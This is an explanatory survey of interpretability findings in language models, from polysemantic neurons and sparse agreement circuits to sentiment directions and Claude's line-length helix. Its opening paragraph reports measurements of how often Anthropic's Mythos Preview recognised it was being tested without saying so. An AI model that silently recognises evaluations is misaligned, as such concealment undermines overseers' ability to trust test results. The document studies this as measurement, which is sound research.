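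Anthropic also used such explanations to estimate how often Mythos Preview recognized a test without saying so. In its automated behavioral tests, 83.0% of the model's turns showed no sign of recognition, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed some, mostly unspoken. As expected, signs of recognition were rarer in ordinary coding work, appearing in seven of about 2,700 turns. The percentages are rough, because a second detector, made by comparing prompts that mention a test with prompts that do not, agreed only weakly with the explanations.

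According to *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also proposed moving away from reverse-engineering whole networks. The team would instead judge its tools by their results on smaller test tasks related to safety. The review supports the change but objects that the team does not explain how researchers would notice if a test task stopped reflecting the safety problem it stands for.

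None of these methods measures what percentage of a frontier model's computation people understand. The 60% to 80% figure from natural language autoencoders refers to the activations at one layer, and Opus 4.6 was at the lower end of the three models tested. Rebuilding a layer's activations shows what information is present there, but not how earlier layers produced it or which parts later layers use. An attribution graph addresses those questions for one reply at a time, and its error terms represent the part it doesn't explain.

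## Which findings hold in large language models?

Researchers have looked in large language models for much of what was found earlier in image classifiers, LSTMs and word vectors, and they usually found it, but seldom in a single unit. Models represent sentiment as a direction that involves many entries of the residual stream, and the number of characters in a line as a position along a curve in six dimensions. An LSTM relied on two units to match distant verbs to their subjects, while a transformer uses a few hundred neurons for a similar task.

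### Neurons with several names

In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues published *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They collected the sentences that most activated a neuron in the transformer BERT and often found a clear theme. When they drew the sentences from a different collection of texts, the same neuron seemed to have a different theme. They found the same problem with directions. Any one collection covers only a narrow slice of possible sentences, so a label based on it may describe the collection as much as the neuron or direction.

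In 2023 Wes Gurnee and colleagues, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, measured how few neurons a classifier needs to recognize a feature of a text, such as its language. In early layers, the classifier needed combinations of polysemantic neurons to recognize many features. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to represent only one feature.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, also start from the view that most neurons are polysemantic, but they look for the separate meanings in a neuron's weights. As Liu and Deng did for autoencoder features, they use the model's output vectors to calculate how strongly the neuron promotes each token, which gives a list z. A neuron with a single meaning should promote a few related tokens strongly and leave the rest alone. Kurtosis measures this:

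Kurt(z) = average of (z_v − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here z_v is the value for token v, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the list. If a neuron adds 1 to the scores of 10 out of 10,000 tokens and nothing to the others, the kurtosis is about 998, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

Avrahamy and colleagues compared neurons that other researchers had linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median single-concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo 7B. Neurons with one clear meaning therefore exist, but they seem to be exceptions.

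For other neurons, a program searched for vectors that stay close to the neuron's weights and have high kurtosis. After each search it masked the tokens it had found and searched again, 50 times per neuron. The experiment covered 100 randomly chosen neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B and two layers of Gemma 2 2B. A language model then described each vector and wrote 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that did not. A vector passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. In Llama, 71% of the vectors passed in one layer and 58% in the other. In Gemma, 46% and 47% passed. The random baseline scored 17% to 25%, and sparse autoencoder features matched to the same neurons scored 33% to 49%.

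Removing one part from a neuron's weights weakened the neuron's response to the matching texts and largely preserved its other responses. A neuron with no single accurate name can therefore often be described by several. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' count of four or five groups of triggers per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers fixed the number of parts at 50 in advance, and many of the parts failed the test, so 50 is not a count of meanings.

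### Subjects and verbs

Neurons that are hard to name can still form a small circuit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject. They used four sets of templated sentences. One set contains beginnings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", not "has". For each set, they chose neurons using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs.

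Their measure, m, is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a set of neurons C, they let those neurons work normally, fixed all the others at their average activations, and calculated

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m(M) is the measure for the intact model and m(∅) is the measure with every neuron fixed. With invented numbers, if m is 4.0 for the intact model, 0.5 with every neuron fixed and 3.85 with only C working, the faithfulness is (3.85 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5), or 0.96. Arora and colleagues also fixed C and left the other neurons working. If C contains everything that matters, the same formula should give a value near 0.

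About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features had to be about the same size to score as well. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, and Arora and colleagues closed the gap by changing what they counted as a neuron and how they chose the important ones.

A perceptron in a transformer combines the activations of its hidden neurons into a shorter vector, which it adds to the residual stream. Earlier studies had treated the entries of that vector as the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the hidden neurons instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that the hidden neurons work better because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which is the usual reason given for studying single units. Bau and colleagues had seen a similar contrast in AlexNet,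 where rotating a layer removed most of its concept detectors.

Nobody can test every set of 200 neurons, so researchers estimate each neuron's contribution and keep the highest:

score(v) = [v(x) − v(x′)] · ∂m/∂v

The bracket is the difference between the neuron's activation on the original sentence x and on the version x′ with the other grammatical number. The last factor is the gradient of m. A gradient at one point can be misleading when the network's response is strongly curved. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several steps between the two activations (ten in this study), but the result is still noisy in deep models.

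Arora and colleagues instead used a method called RelP. Like an attribution graph, it holds the attention patterns fixed. It also fixes the normalization and the nonlinearity in each neuron's response, which leaves a computation simple enough for one gradient calculation. A hidden neuron in Llama multiplies two numbers, and the gradient method credits each number with the full product. If the numbers are 3 and 4, each is credited with 12, for a total of 24. Halving the gradient restores the correct total of 12. The researchers used these approximations only to select the neurons and ran the final tests on the original model.

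Arora and colleagues reach the figure of 200 by counting a neuron separately at each word position, so one neuron that matters at three words counts three times. They fixed only the perceptron neurons in this test, so attention could still carry information from the subject to the verb. The 200 neurons therefore account for nearly all of the perceptron neurons' contribution to the task, but not for the whole computation. The test sentences are short and follow templates, although similar tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B also gave small circuits.

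A small circuit can also be hard to interpret. When the researchers pruned connections instead of neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to keep more than 80% of the effect. Some neurons in the circuit for "The secretaries near the cars" make obvious sense. One is active on plural words in several languages, including English acronyms such as "EVs" and Russian adjectives. Another tends to be active before forms of "to be". But the automatic labels for other high-scoring neurons mention production processes or the word "Times". Either those labels are poor or the neurons are polysemantic and affect agreement through a response that the label omits. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

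Lakretz and colleagues found that grammatical number was far more concentrated in their LSTM, where removing either of two units out of 1,300 reduced accuracy on hard sentences to about chance. In Arora and colleagues' study of Llama, the highest contribution scores at the subject noun decline gradually (0.151, 0.112, 0.090), and no pair stands apart. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Arora and colleagues measured scores instead of accuracy and did not report removing neurons one at a time. Network design may explain part of the difference. An LSTM has to keep in memory whether the subject is singular or plural until the verb arrives, whereas attention lets a transformer retrieve that information from earlier in the sentence. The LSTM also spread this information over many units when the verb came soon after the subject.

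Single neurons in Llama can still have a large effect on other tasks. Arora and colleagues gave the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, their method selected 257 neurons. They sorted 23 of these, chosen for their meaningful labels, into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model output the capitals of other states.

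One "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, was active on the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers changed the top answer from the capital to the state in more than half of the 50 questions by scaling the neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value. This is stronger evidence than some older attempts to control a unit, such as those that needed a value of −50 to change the tense of a translation, because the neuron stayed close to its ordinary range.

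### Sentiment along a direction

Transformers have something similar to the sentiment neuron, but it is a direction in activation space instead of a single unit. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of openly available models. They filled the gaps in a review template, "I thought this movie was ..., I ... it", with positive or negative words and recorded the residual stream at the adjective.

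Tigges and colleagues found a direction for sentiment in five ways. The simplest was to subtract the average activation for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. Others included fitting a classifier and splitting the activations into two clusters without labels. The five directions were similar, with cosines between 0.73 and 0.99, while the cosine with a random direction was at most 0.024. As the researchers expected, none was concentrated in a few entries of the residual stream, so a search through single entries would have missed sentiment.

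To test whether the model uses the direction, they exchanged only that part of the activations between two texts with opposite sentiment:

h′ = h + [(h* − h) · v] v

Here h is the activation for the text the model is reading, h* is the activation for the opposite text, and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. On the template reviews, the best direction reversed the model's preferred answer every time, and a random direction never did. On SST, the movie-review excerpts from the sentiment-neuron tests, the best direction reversed 53.5% of the answers, while directions from the four simpler methods reversed 12% to 17%. The best direction came from a method that adjusts v until the exchange changes the output, and Tigges and colleagues warn that this can overfit.

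They also ablated the direction without retraining anything, a test that the experiments on the sentiment neuron in OpenAI's network had not included. They used reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the direction at every word and every layer lowered accuracy to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. The model therefore depends on this direction for about three quarters of its accuracy above chance on these reviews. The rest could come from other directions or other parts of the network.

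Removing the sentiment direction only at the commas caused an 18-point drop, almost half of the total loss, although commas have no sentiment of their own. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the model collects the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that follows it and later reads it from there. In longer stories, they inserted irrelevant sentences after a character's stated preference. As the preference got further away, the answer depended more on the period that ended it, until the period mattered slightly more than the words of the preference. The sentiment neuron found in 2017 had behaved similarly, with its value shifting at the ends of phrases and sentences.

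Tigges and colleagues asked in their limitations section whether they had found a universal sentiment direction or only what several more specific directions have in common. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this question. Du, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write 3,536 texts about 221 events, such as a restaurant moving a reservation, with a positive and a negative version of each event in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences. They then subtracted the activations for the negative version from those for the positive one in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models.

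Averaged over many events, these differences pointed in nearly the same direction as the average from the training events, with median cosines between 0.953 and 0.975. But the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical single difference. Both can be true because the other parts of the differences can cancel out in the average. For example, the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) average to (1, 0), the shared direction, which accounts for only 1 of each difference's squared length of 5, or 20%.

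Some of the remaining difference is systematic. After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still identify the tone and the audience from what was left more often than with shuffled labels. When they added a tone component to Llama's activations, blinded judges preferred the steered output for the target tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of the outputs kept the requested sentiment. A single sentiment direction is therefore real and useful, but it captures only what many different changes have in common and leaves out most of each change. GPT-4o wrote all the texts, so some of the tone differences may reflect its writing style.

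According to Du and colleagues, other work from 2026 maps emotions more broadly, including how pleasant and intense they are. Anthropic's experiments with steering Mythos Preview toward calm or frustration also treated emotional states as directions, not units.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

Karpathy's line-length cell is the best-documented case of a finding that changed form. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study that first appeared in October 2025, describes the cell's modern counterpart, the mechanism Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to decide where to break lines of a fixed width.

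Predicting line breaks is harder for a transformer than it was for Karpathy's network, which read one character at a time. Claude receives tokens with no indication of their length, and it also has to work out the line width from earlier lines. In one test prompt, lines are about 50 characters wide and the last line has reached 42. The model should write the next word if it is "tin", but start a new line if it is "aluminum", which would not fit. On ordinary prose rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model predicted the breaks well by the third line.

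A large dictionary of sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, contained ten that were each active in a different part of a line of text. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters into the line and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges grew wider further along. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 divided up orientations in much the same way.

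The ten features are pieces of one continuous curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. Within those dimensions, the averages form a curve that resembles a helix. Two or three neighboring features are active at a time, and their strengths together indicate a position on the curve.

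The model represents the character count along a curve through several dimensions, which keeps neighboring counts distinguishable while all the vectors stay about the same length. Along a single direction, 150 counts would have to be either so close together that they are easily confused, or spread over very long vectors, which the model's normalization steps would shrink. A simpler test would not have revealed the curve, because a weighted sum of activations predicts the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect), which would suggest a single direction.

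A curve also makes it possible to detect the end of the line. Suppose the model places count i and line width k on a circle, with an angle θ for each character. An attention head can rotate one of them by a fixed offset ε and then compare the two with a dot product, which gives

match = cos( θ(k − i − ε) )

The match is highest when exactly ε characters remain. With θ = 2 degrees and ε = 4, a count of 46 gives a match of 1 for a line width of 50 and 0.5 for a width of 80. If the model stored each quantity as a plain number, the dot product would be lower for the nearly full line (46 × 50 = 2,300) than for the one with plenty of room (46 × 80 = 3,680), when it should be higher.

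Claude 3.5 Haiku has attention heads that perform such a rotation, although the real curve is more complicated than a circle. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in perpendicular dimensions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. On real text, that boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

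Karpathy and colleagues did not test whether their network relied on its line-length cell. Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions that represent the character count from one early layer, and predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the averages for other counts, and the model's line-break predictions changed accordingly.

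The researchers also used the explanation to predict correctly how the model would fail. The heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which programmers' tools use to mark the start of a list of changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the prompt about aluminum without changing the line's length, it drew the attention of these heads and the model no longer predicted the line break. Most of 180 other two-character insertions had only moderate effects, and most of the few that caused serious disruption looked like code.

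The evidence is unusually thorough, but it concerns one behavior in one model, and the researchers did not determine how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. Sparse features were important to the discovery. The researchers first trained classifiers for quantities they had guessed in advance, but made little progress because the model represents different ones. They learned what to measure from the features, and the curve then gave a simpler description than ten separate features.

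### Arithmetic inside a transformer

Fournier and colleagues tested word-vector arithmetic on the input vectors of transformers, before any layer had processed them. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied later layers, in models with 124 million to 176 billion weights. They used tasks such as naming a country's capital, capitalizing a word and putting a verb into the past tense.

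Suppose a model has to give the capital of Poland. In the cases they describe, the residual stream at the last position first comes to favor "Poland" as the next word. A perceptron in a later layer then adds a vector o, and the favored word becomes "Warsaw":

h_Poland + o → Warsaw

Adding the same vector o in a prompt about China makes the model favor "Beijing", so o works like "capital of". This resembles the 2013 claim that one difference between vectors can stand for a relation. It also avoids the main objection to the original test, because the model chooses from its whole vocabulary and no rule excludes "Poland" as an answer.

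The finding covers only a few kinds of relation. Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism when the model had to recall an answer from its training, but not when it could copy the answer from the prompt. Later layers process the sum further, so the added vector need not match the full difference between the vectors for a country and its capital. This may be why the mechanism works for capitals even though those differences were inconsistent in word2vec.

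Some quantities lie on curves, so addition along a fixed direction does not fully describe how models represent them. Fel and colleagues reached the same conclusion about curve detectors in image classifiers. Besides the character counts in Claude, Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Modell and colleagues that found similar curves for colors, dates of the year and years of the twentieth century. They also cite several studies in which language models arrange numbers in a helix and add them by rotation. Directions still describe features well if the features are either present or absent, or vary between two poles, as sentiment does. For a quantity with many distinct values, a single direction can predict the value well but misdescribe how the model stores it.

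### Do separately trained models learn the same neurons?

Few neurons reappear when researchers train the same language model again from different random weights. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee, Theo Horsley and colleagues compared neurons across models trained from five random starting points. They measured how strongly the activations of each pair of neurons correlated over 100 million tokens, much as Anthony Bau and colleagues had done with translation networks. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had a counterpart that was consistently active on the same text.

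These recurring neurons usually had clear interpretations. Avrahamy and colleagues note that they also have high kurtosis and cluster in the middle and late layers. The neurons that are easiest to interpret therefore seem most likely to recur, which supports the reasoning of Anthony Bau's group that recurrence is a sign of importance. However, the models were small, and getting a comparable figure for a frontier model would require training it several times.

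Directions and circuits seem to recur more widely than individual neurons. Researchers have found a sentiment direction in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. These models all represent the distinction between positive and negative sentiment, but a direction in one model has no fixed correspondence to a direction in another. For the question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues found six groups of neurons that match the steps found earlier in a Claude model by Anthropic's researchers, who used learned features instead of neurons. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because Arora and colleagues selected 23 neurons by hand from 257 after reading their labels, and they knew which steps the earlier study had reported.

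The table sets each finding beside its form in language models.

| Finding | Original form | Form in language models | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that match a nameable concept | Many channels in the later layers of image classifiers | Some neurons with one clear meaning; most with several | Strong that both kinds exist; weak on how common each is |
| Grammatical number | Two long-range units in an LSTM, with other units for short distances | About 200 neurons, counted separately at each word | Strong for templated sentences; little evidence for ordinary text |
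| Sentiment | One LSTM cell, nearly sufficient to classify long reviews | A direction spread over many entries of the residual stream | Strong that smaller models use it; newer models add tone and audience |
| Position in a line | One LSTM cell | A curve in six dimensions, divided among ten features | Very strong, but for one model |
| Open quotation | One LSTM cell | None of the studies in this section looked for it | None |
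| Arithmetic for relations | Differences between word vectors | A vector that a perceptron adds in a later layer | Moderate, for a few relations |
| Units that recur across networks | Similar units in translation networks and image classifiers | 1% to 5% of neurons in small models | Good for small models; unknown for the largest |
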